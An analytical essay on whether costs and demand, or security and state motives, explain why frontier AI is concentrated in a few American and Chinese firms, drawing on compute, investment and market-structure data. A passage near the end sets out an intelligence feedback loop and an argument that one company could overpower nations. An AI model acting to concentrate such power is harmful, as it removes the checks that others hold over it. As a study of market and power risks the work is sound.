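# Do political and military motives help explain why advanced AI is concentrated in a few firms and states?

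## What is concentrated, and two ways to explain it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Few companies can build one, and nearly all of them are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division) or Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot). They train their models on specialised chips that fill data centres. They also need this computing capacity, or compute, to run the models for customers, and most firms and governments cannot afford enough of it.

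The economic account of this concentration holds that costs, demand, economies of scale and the pursuit of profit are enough to explain it. The political account holds that the explanation also needs motives such as security, military advantage, national independence, prestige or control over others. The dispute is hard to settle because "concentration" can refer to how many companies can build frontier models, where those companies and their chips are, or who may use the finished models. An explanation that works for one of these may fail for the others.

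### Producers, places and users

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies working alone made 87 of them and universities working alone made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list does not cover every model released, and it includes models well behind the frontier.

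Data on compute give a narrower picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading American developers were using in December 2025. It expresses the capacity of different AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
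|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together still probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably went to uses such as smaller language models, recommendation systems and image generators.

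OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, mostly from hyperscalers, the companies that own data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that five of these, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The concentrated market for advanced AI therefore depends on a concentrated market for compute, and some companies are in both. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and rents chips to it. Epoch AI notes that its ownership figures rest on company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates, leave out chips smuggled into China, and convert chips to H100 equivalents using their rated peak speed, not their performance on real work.

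In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The share owned by Chinese companies, rather than located in China, was smaller, at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Smuggling makes both Chinese figures less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies can also rent compute in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI notes American rules generally allow, and this compute doesn't count towards China's 10%.

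America's lead over China is much smaller in models than in chips. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, but Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average and never by more than 14. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. In 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea five. (The web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China.) China has about a seventh as many chips as the United States, yet its laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier. Using the share of compute to measure capability therefore overstates America's lead over China, though not the lead both countries have over everyone else.

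Use of the models is widespread, with OpenAI alone serving around a billion people, but the power to end that use is concentrated. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, an internet connection to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. The developer can close that connection at any time. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that nobody can withdraw. The best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Governments can also cut off access. After a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department about foreign users, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access is now "a privilege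 granted by the producing state".

### The economic account

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) begins with a developer's costs. A developer pays for chips, data and staff before it sells anything. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost an estimated $100 million or more. Answering one more query costs very little, so the average cost of an answer falls as customers multiply, and a newcomer has to win a large market quickly or charge more than the incumbent. There are also economies of scope, because one model, with small adjustments, can both plan a holiday and check computer code. A single company can therefore serve many industries for less than a group of specialists could.

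Other inputs take time to acquire, even for firms with money. Most engineers who can build frontier models already work for the leaders, and others need years to learn the skill. Large technology companies hold most of the data that people generate online. Chips are scarce, and developers that used to publish their methods now keep them secret. Network effects, the gain in a product's value to each user as more people use it, matter less here than for social media. Conversations with users can help improve a model, but Vipra and Korinek judged such effects "relatively minor". They expected the frontier to tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several, with lively competition among less advanced models. That tendency has been slow to appear. In a later article, *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) described fierce competition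 among the leading players but still thought that scale and scope might concentrate the market.

To explain why so many of the producers are in California and none of the leading ones is German, the economic account must add that the scarce inputs were already in a few places. Marty and Warin (2025) argue in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* that the barriers that keep new firms out also keep most countries out, because companies in a handful of countries own the data and the computing clusters. Private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States, including $218 billion in California, and $12.4 billion in China (The Next Web, 2026). These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. Even a founder with no political or military motives would have good reason to settle near San Francisco.

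The economic explanation predicts that a developer will sell access to anyone who can pay, because an extra customer costs little, and will keep the model's parameters secret so that people go on paying. Economists can also explain why a company would give its model away. Vipra and Korinek read Meta's free releases as the strategy of a firm that had missed its chance to be first and wanted to lead the open-source field instead. The economic explanation therefore covers both open and closed models, which may make it a little too flexible.

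Some economists doubt that the barriers are so high. Marty and Warin cite Abbott and Marar, who argue that open data, synthetic data and better algorithms let small companies catch up. A Google memo leaked in 2023 made a similar case about open-source rivals. The doubters can also point to DeepSeek's efficient models of January 2025, but Marty and Warin think such efficiency reduces the need for compute only slightly and doesn't remove the advantage of scale. If the doubters are right, concentration should fade, and if it persisted, there would have to be another cause. That cause need not be political, since the leaders might simply keep outspending everyone else.

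### The political account

Ian Hogarth's essay *AI Nationalism* (2018) is an early and full statement of the political account. Hogarth, a technology investor, expected machine learning progress to unsettle relations between states by creating vast businesses and destroying millions of jobs, by bringing new weapons, and eventually by speeding up science, so that the leading country might, for example, be the first to build a working fusion reactor. He predicted that governments would have to respond, and that in an accelerating arms race they would support national champions (companies a state backs because it wants a domestic producer), block foreign takeovers and compete for talent.

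The essay ranks nine things a government can do, from the most common, paying for university research, to the rarest, nationalising companies. Blocking foreign acquisitions, investments and partnerships is near the rare end. Hogarth expected governments to do far more at that end of the list. In 2018 the United States had already blocked a $117 billion takeover of the chip designer Qualcomm, and France had announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would require government approval.

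Two of the essay's judgements no longer hold. Hogarth expected the US government to bring no antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because it would care more about its strength against China. But the Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. Hogarth also noted that the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, which Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory match. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, not much less than the entire British defence budget that the essay mentions (£45 billion). Some countries that could in theory have afforded to compete in 2018 no longer can, which supports the economic explanation.

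A defender of the political account can accept all of the economics above. Even if costs limited the world to a dozen producers, it would still matter that governments shut some out by denying them chips, keep others in business with public money, block the sale of promising laboratories to foreigners and decide which foreigners may use the systems. Founders can also act on non-economic motives, such as when they build a company to keep a rival from controlling the technology. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national security, acknowledges that early AI development has been "heavily market-based" but predicts that access to compute and AI will depend more on strategic interest from now on.

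Political motives can also spread AI development across more countries. Stanford HAI reports that more and more governments want sovereign AI, meaning AI they can build, run or control without depending on foreigners, even while advanced models and large-scale compute remain in a few countries. The same wish for independence that leads one state to hoard capability leads others to fund their own laboratories. If this funding had a stronger effect than the hoarding, politics would increase the number of AI producers.

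### What "fully explained" means

A government can act from a political motive without changing the outcome, for example by banning exports of a chip that no foreigner wanted. Finding a political motive is therefore not enough to show that the explanation needs one. Economics fully explains an outcome if the outcome would have been the same without the non-economic motive, given the same costs, demand and technology. It does not fully explain the outcome if, without that motive, fewer companies would have survived, the chips would have gone to another country, or a customer would have kept access.

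This standard favours the economic account in one respect. If profit and security would each have produced the same result alone, the result remains when security is removed, so the economic account passes. The security motives of generals and ministers then add nothing to the explanation, even if they were sincere.

It also matters how far back the comparison goes. Hogarth cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that states have long paid for risky research, through universities or the military, and that companies have then turned it into products. If every military motive of the past eighty years were removed, there might be no chip industry, which would support the political account but explain little about AI. It is more useful to remove the motive only from the decision in question, such as a subsidy or a licence rule, and leave the rest of the world as the decision-makers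 found it.

Economic and political motives are hard to separate when a state seeks national wealth in order to have power. Hogarth describes this motive throughout his essay. He suggests that the country that invests best in AI may end up the richest, and he quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee's fear that countries which cannot tax foreign AI companies will become economically dependent on America or China. A minister who funds a data centre for these reasons wants both wealth and power, and we cannot tell from speeches how much each motive matters.

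If a state that cared only about its citizens' income would have made the same decision, the wish for power made no difference and the decision counts as economic. A political motive helps explain a decision only when the state gives up income for power, for example by buying from a worse supplier because it is domestic, or by forgoing sales to hold a rival back. Two countries can both gain wealth but cannot both gain strength relative to each other, so a state that wants relative strength may accept a loss as long as its rival loses more.

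Even this can mislead, because a monopolist may also turn down money now to earn more in ten years, for example by refusing to supply a competitor. But a company with that motive would refuse competitors in any country. Long-term profit is a poor explanation when the refusal also covers hospitals and universities that compete with nobody and have only a nationality in common.

### Evidence that fits both accounts

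Much of the evidence cited in this debate, such as the scale of spending, fits both explanations. Epoch AI estimated that investment in AI chips and data centres was on course to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Companies would spend that much if they expected an enormous market, but they and their governments would also do so if they expected the winner to dominate the loser.

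Talk of a race is also weak evidence of political or military motives. Firms race for customers, and Hogarth used "arms race" mostly as a metaphor for rivals who gain by being stronger than each other. A company can also appeal to national power to protect itself. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

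Secrecy also fits both accounts. When OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, it gave both competition and safety as reasons. The power that comes with concentration is not evidence that anyone sought it. In the working-paper version of their article, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn that concentration in the AI market could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power, but they base their whole argument on costs.

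### Five tests

The accounts do part company on five questions.

| Test | Economic account | Political account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do actors refuse paying customers or better suppliers because of nationality? | No. Refusals follow price, credit and commercial rivalry | Yes, even at a loss |
| 2. Does investment continue where nobody expects a commercial return? | No. The money goes elsewhere | Yes, often with public funds |
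| 3. Does state action add or remove producers, compared with what the market would support? | No. Costs and demand set the number | Yes, in either direction |
| 4. Does capability follow alliances, or market size, energy and talent? | Market size, energy and talent | Alliances |
| 5. Do changes in access follow security events or changes in cost? | Changes in cost | Security events |

Each of these tests can mislead. A refusal on grounds of nationality (test 1) is usually clear enough, but when chips are scarce, it costs the seller little. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as the binding limit on new computing capacity in 2026. A seller that turns a Chinese buyer away in such a year may lose nothing, because an American buyer takes the same chip, even though nationality still decided who got it. A refusal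 also reveals the government's motive, not the company's, when the company is obeying an export control, a rule that requires government permission to supply foreigners.

For investment (test 2), losses don't prove that nobody expects a profit. Woodward and Rogoyski remark that most commercial frontier developers have a debt-to-income ratio that few other industries would tolerate. Yet according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and an investor who saw that growth could lose money for years and still expect a good return. The test therefore depends on evidence of what investors expected when they committed the money or, better still, of what they did once they expected less.

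Nobody can observe how many producers a market would support on its own (test 3). In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought it might be one or a few. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their later work, counted at least 14 companies in the frontier market in October 2024. Single decisions are easier to judge. Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory, for £400 million in 2014, and the British government did not stop it. Hogarth regretted the sale but reckoned that DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars by 2018 to carry out the same plans alone. Britain lost ownership of its leading laboratory through an ordinary sale to a richer buyer, which the economic account explains by itself. If the government had blocked the sale to keep the laboratory British, that would have been evidence of political or military motives.

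Alliances and markets overlap (test 4) because America's allies are mostly rich countries, so a data centre in Japan or Germany fits either explanation. Countries with demand and energy but lower standing with the American government help more in telling the two explanations apart. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, discusses an American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, that sorted countries into tiers and limited the chips most of them could buy. The top tier excluded India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which was on course to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026.

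Timing (test 5) is the weakest of the five tests when used alone. Security incidents involving AI have become so frequent that almost any change in access will follow one. A developer that rations its best model may also just be short of chips, especially in a year like 2026, when the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months. The scope of a restriction is a better guide than its date, because a shortage wouldn't explain cutting off foreigners while still serving citizens. A new capability can also make a model more valuable to paying customers and more dangerous in the wrong hands at the same time, which makes timing even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported one such model in 2026, which finds flaws in every major operating system.

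## The market for frontier models since GPT-4

The economic account is strongest in explaining the number of producers, and the market has changed enough since 2023 to test it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and held a clear technical lead for months. At the end of that year, OpenAI's products and Microsoft's, which ran on the same models, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google's share was 7%. By November 2024, OpenAI had lost its technical lead. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories whose models scored above the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users choose the better of two models' answers. The top four were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic, and users would prefer the first-ranked laboratory's answer to the fourth's only about 58% of the time.

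A market on its way to natural monopoly should not look like that for long. Korinek and Vipra still thought it might concentrate because of what it costs developers to build a model and to run it.

### What a developer pays for

A developer pays once for pre-training, the computation that produces a general model. It may then pay much less for fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular use, before paying for inference, the computation behind each answer. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 syllables of text from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to what the computation cost OpenAI. A training cost of $130 million comes to $130 per customer for a developer with a million customers and $1.30 for one with a hundred million, so the smaller developer cannot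 match the larger one's price without a loss.

The fixed cost keeps rising, partly because developers can estimate what they will get for it. Before buying chips, they can use scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and model performance, to predict how much a model will improve. Over 15 years the training compute of leading models grew about fourfold a year, and spending on it about threefold. Korinek and Vipra pointed out that the same growth would produce a trillion-dollar model by the end of the decade, but that it must eventually slow because no industry can outgrow the whole economy indefinitely.

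Economies of scope spread the cost over industries as well as customers, and a company that buys one AI service is easy to sell another. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the Anthropic customers who had generated at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year used both its developer platform and one of its applications. The share was about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

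Data and talent are hard to buy quickly. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking the programs that OpenAI uses to collect text, so a newcomer could no longer collect for free what the first laboratories had. Developers can instead use synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, but generating it takes compute, so the shortage of data partly becomes a shortage of chips. Engineers also want to work where the chips and other good engineers are, and a new laboratory usually has to pay a premium to hire them from a leading one. Universities lose talent to industry too. In 2022, 73% of people with new doctorates in AI went into industry, up from 21% in 2004, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation.

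Running a model for customers is no longer a minor expense. Training and serving customers together took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026, as 吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic更新招股书* ("Anthropic updates its prospectus"). Demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had reserved, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at well above its usual cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. At least in that quarter, serving additional customers cost more than serving the first ones. Economies of scale in training are as strong as Korinek and Vipra thought, but while chips are scarce, the rising cost of serving customers offsets some of them.

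### Economies of scale are not network effects

A network effect makes a product better for each user as more people join. People often use the term for any advantage of size, including economies of scale, which help customers only through a lower price. Korinek and Vipra found little direct network effect in frontier models, since a person who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing when somebody else signs up.

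The indirect version, in which users' conversations help improve the model, is small and may not protect the leading firm. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Korinek and Vipra cite, showed that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before.

Network effects helped turn the digital platforms of the early 2000s into near-monopolies. Like the market for frontier models, those markets began with a pioneer, followed by many entrants and years of losses. Eventually most firms could not bear the losses, and the one or few that survived began to earn monopoly profits, a process economists call tipping. Korinek and Vipra list four causes: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from data, and users' tendency to stay with what they know. Economies of scale and scope apply fully to frontier models, but network effects and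 feedback from data are much weaker.

Businesses have not behaved as if they were captive, although Korinek and Vipra took inertia seriously as a barrier. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers, according to a count by the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A count of paying customers doesn't show how many switched, how many were new and how many pay both companies. Even so, neither OpenAI's head start nor the economies of scale that came with it kept a rival from passing the company.

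Vertical integration could still concentrate the market. A company integrates vertically when it owns its suppliers or distributors, or ties itself closely to them. Google, for example, designs chips, trains models on them and builds the models into Gmail. Integration can lower prices, because a single firm adds only one profit margin, but it can also let a company cut its rivals off from something they need. Korinek and Vipra worried about Microsoft, which in 2024 was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. Microsoft could have crippled OpenAI by restricting its access to computing power. But OpenAI found other suppliers, signing with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI.

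Suppliers have also become part-owners of their customers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. A chip company is better off with several large buyers than with one that can dictate prices, so these investments may keep more laboratories in business than would survive on their own. They also make it harder for newcomers without such investors to compete.

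### How many firms the market can support

A standard model of competition that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot gives a rough idea of how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a fixed total S on AI models whatever the price. Each of n identical firms pays a fixed cost F, then decides how much to sell, and receives revenue of S/n. The more rivals a firm has, the less it can hold its price above its running cost, and in equilibrium the share of the price left after running costs is 1/n. Each firm therefore earns S/n × 1/n, or S/n², towards its fixed cost. New firms enter as long as S/n² covers F, so n is about the square root of S/F, rounded down.

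The numbers below are invented and serve only as illustrations.

| Illustration | Customers' spending (S) | Fixed cost each firm pays (F) | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One market | 200 | 20 | 3 |
| Two markets with no trade between them | 180 and 20 | 20 | 3 + 1 |
| One market, with the state paying 75% of every firm's fixed cost | 200 | 5 | 6 |
| A market four times as large | 800 | 20 | 6 |
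| A market four times as large, with fixed costs four times as high | 800 | 80 | 3 |

In the single market, three firms earn 22.2 each, enough to cover the cost of 20. A fourth firm stays out because its entry would cut each firm's earnings to 12.5.

When a trade barrier divides the market, the larger part still supports three firms, which now only just break even, and the smaller part supports one. (The formula is very rough for a single seller, because a monopolist whose customers spend a fixed sum could raise its price without limit.) The world then has four producers instead of three, and it pays for training four times instead of three. The barrier has made room for a producer that open trade would have kept out, although nothing has become cheaper and nobody is richer. If the smaller market had been worth 19, it would have had no producer.

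In this model, a subsidy that covers 75% of every firm's fixed cost, F, doubles the number of firms from three to six, because the number is inversely proportional to the square root of F. The state pays each of the six firms 15, or 90 in total, which is nearly half of what customers spend. A subsidy to a single national champion changes where the producers are but not how many there are. The champion enters as a fourth firm because it can earn 12.5 and has to pay only 5. The other three now earn 12.5 each against a cost of 20, so one of them drops out before the next round of training. That leaves three firms again, one of them with a different nationality.

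The fourth row implies that growth in demand should slowly reduce concentration. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton's comparison of food and drink industries in six countries, explains why it often doesn't. Where the fixed cost is just the price of a factory, a larger market has room for more firms. But where firms can win customers by spending more on advertising or research, a larger market raises the reward for being best, so firms spend more. The fixed cost then grows with the market, as in the last row of the table, and the number of firms stays the same.

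Sutton's argument fits frontier AI well. Customers largely agree on which model is better, developers can use scaling laws to plan spending on improvements, and most of the cost of those improvements is fixed. Korinek and Vipra reach a similar view in their own analysis. They argue that rising training costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, while growing demand makes room for more. They could not tell whether costs or demand would rise faster.

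The formula may still overstate entrants' prospects. If customers saw all models as identical and firms competed on price alone, the price would fall to the running cost, so nobody would recover the cost of training and only one firm could last. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to this, since prices barely covered running costs. Several firms can survive only if their models differ enough for customers to care, or if investors cover the losses.

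### Entrants and survivors

The count of 16 laboratories makes the market of November 2024 sound more open than it was. It covers laboratories that had passed a level of performance first reached 20 months earlier, the price of which had already collapsed. Far fewer laboratories were at the frontier itself.

xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer could get in. Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. That is quite a condition. Three smaller laboratories gave up their independence in the same year. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the people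 involved had realised how quickly rising costs were reducing the number of firms the market could support.

Since then the leading group has changed its order more than its membership. All four leaders of November 2024 were still training frontier models two years later. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved from fourth place to first by June 2026, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in August, more than 50% above OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's quarterly growth had slowed to 18% and its losses had deepened. Epoch AI judged in May that Google DeepMind was behind both companies in software agents but still a strong competitor, and that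 Meta was spending heavily to catch up. Alibaba was already close to the leaders in 2024, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have since joined the frontier group, though the Chinese laboratories earn much less than the American ones.

xAI itself has become part of SpaceX and, in part, a landlord. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. It has not left the field, since it also planned to expand the second site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. But somebody whose main aim was to stop a rival would hardly hand over a data centre to that rival. Chips go to the company that can earn most from them, even when the seller competes with it, and the economic account predicts exactly that. Google does the same on a larger scale.

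### Can the leaders pay for the next model?

The argument that the laboratories have almost no business, and so must be funded for reasons other than profit, has become much weaker since the start of 2026. As late as December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown*. The table gives the later results that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

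| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after buying expensive short-term compute. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on its convertible notes.) In terms of the entry formula, Anthropic was roughly covering its running and fixed costs, which suggests that competition had become less ruinous than in 2024. But Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts still reduced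 revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose nearly fivefold. For this one company, over one year, demand grew faster than costs, which leaves more room for other firms. Some of that demand may have shifted from OpenAI, in which case Anthropic's growth does not reflect growth in the market as a whole.

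Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and holds $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. About $70 billion falls due within a year, roughly equal to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. 吕 adds that about half of the total falls due by the end of 2030 and that some $214 billion depends on conditions, such as whether Anthropic's partners can finance their data centres. The largest sums go to Broadcom ($161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX's AI division (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion), according to Hindustan Times. These commitments are an example of the rising fixed costs that Sutton describes. A new laboratory would have to find suppliers willing to reserve capacity for it on a similar scale, and two of the suppliers listed here compete with Anthropic.

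Outside investors have been willing to fund frontier models. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). People who buy shares on a stock exchange mostly want a return, and the price rose from $83 to $111.50 at the opening. But investors are not equally keen on every laboratory. 吕 writes that OpenAI had reportedly cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. If investors become more selective, the number of laboratories could fall without government action.

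Compute is also becoming more concentrated. Anthropic's spending on it grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that the two together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The rest of the industry is growing fast too, with hyperscalers on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but the two leaders have been growing faster. As a naive illustration, Epoch AI considers what would happen if they started with a 20% share and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled. They would have about 80% within five years. Long before then, the leaders would be competing for the limited supply of chips, and a new entrant could be short of them even if it had the money.

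### How long an advantage lasts

A laboratory that spends billions on a better model soon loses its advantage. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

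The cost of a given level of capability falls fastest at the beginning, by 66% in the first quarter after a model reaches that level, compared with about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a capability may briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. They point out that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for real work. Some of the low prices may also be below cost, with investors covering the losses.

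If a capability earns a premium for only a few months, a developer has to pay F again and again. A company that trained an excellent model and then stopped would soon be selling something that others give away. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws the same conclusion from open models that run on a single consumer chip and trail the frontier by a year or less. Companies must keep improving their models or find some other advantage, such as better links to customers' existing software. This helps explain how the market can be both crowded and concentrated, since many firms can afford to reproduce last year's model but few can afford to keep producing the next one. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected a natural monopoly at the frontier and strong competition behind it. Their forecast of competition has held up better.

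Cheap imitations could still ruin the leading companies if most customers decided that last year's model was good enough. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the frontier companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance, so their customers can choose a better model or a cheaper one without changing supplier. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 supports this view so far.

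### When AI helps to build AI

Everything above assumes that rivals can catch up. Korinek and Vipra describe what they call an intelligence feedback loop, which could prevent this. A laboratory with a better model can use it to write code and run experiments, so it builds the next model sooner and its lead grows with each round. In the extreme case, one laboratory gets so far ahead that it dominates the market. This would be an unusually powerful economy of scale that social media companies did not have.

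In 2024 there were only early signs, such as Google's statement that AI produced over a quarter of its new code. Financial Express reports that by September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase.

吕 describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, which is met when AI makes one year's progress equal to two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace. On 2 November the company told investors that it might soon reach the threshold. Eight days later it said it had reached it, based on what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

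A leading laboratory that speeds up its research doesn't necessarily extend its lead. OpenAI's researchers are using the same kind of help, and their spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If every laboratory speeds up equally, one that is three months behind stays three months behind. But spending on agents doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, so it can't show whether the laboratories are keeping pace with each other.

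Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that even an equal speed-up across companies would matter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, which makes little difference at the usual pace of research. If research ran ten times faster, three months would contain as much progress as thirty months used to, so a follower three months behind would face a far stronger competitor. Cotra thinks a company with such a lead when AI can match human researchers would have a good chance of quickly developing systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

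The effect on the market depends largely on what customers want. A bank that needs today's capability can still buy it from a competitor three months later, so the leader's premium lasts no longer than before. But a company that competes on having the best available model would have to buy from the leader. Korinek and Vipra add that the lead could stop growing if each further improvement becomes harder quickly enough, because the leader's extra help would go into solving harder problems.

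The feedback loop could also give a company a commercial reason to refuse to sell a model, because the model might be worth more as a researcher than as a product. A company with this motive would refuse all buyers, whatever their nationality. Cotra points out that the leader might keep its best system for its own use, and proposes that governments require companies to offer outsiders any model they use internally.

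### What costs and demand leave out

The economic account explains fairly well why a few laboratories lead, why rivals rent each other chips and why many companies can sell models as capable as last year's best. It explains less about how the leading laboratories started. The entire generative AI market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, and several of the laboratories are older than that market. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, and Anthropic began in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose besides profit. Korinek and Vipra conclude that OpenAI does not act only to maximise profit. Even after Anthropic's listing, its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot make it put profit first. The founders' motives are a separate question, but without them the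 economic account cannot explain why the first laboratories entered the market.

The entry formula also takes the borders of the market as given. It can count the firms on each side of a barrier but doesn't explain who put the barrier there. A company that sells software over the internet at low cost would normally treat the world as one market. If American and Chinese developers cannot buy the same chips or serve the same customers, the number and location of producers depend partly on those barriers, and a subsidy to a national champion can move a producer from one country to another without changing the total.

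Access is the hardest part to explain through costs. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for every customer. In the third quarter, it was cutting prices to attract customers and paying extra for compute to serve them, so neither its costs nor the demand for its models can explain the shutdown.

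## Why the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic built their companies

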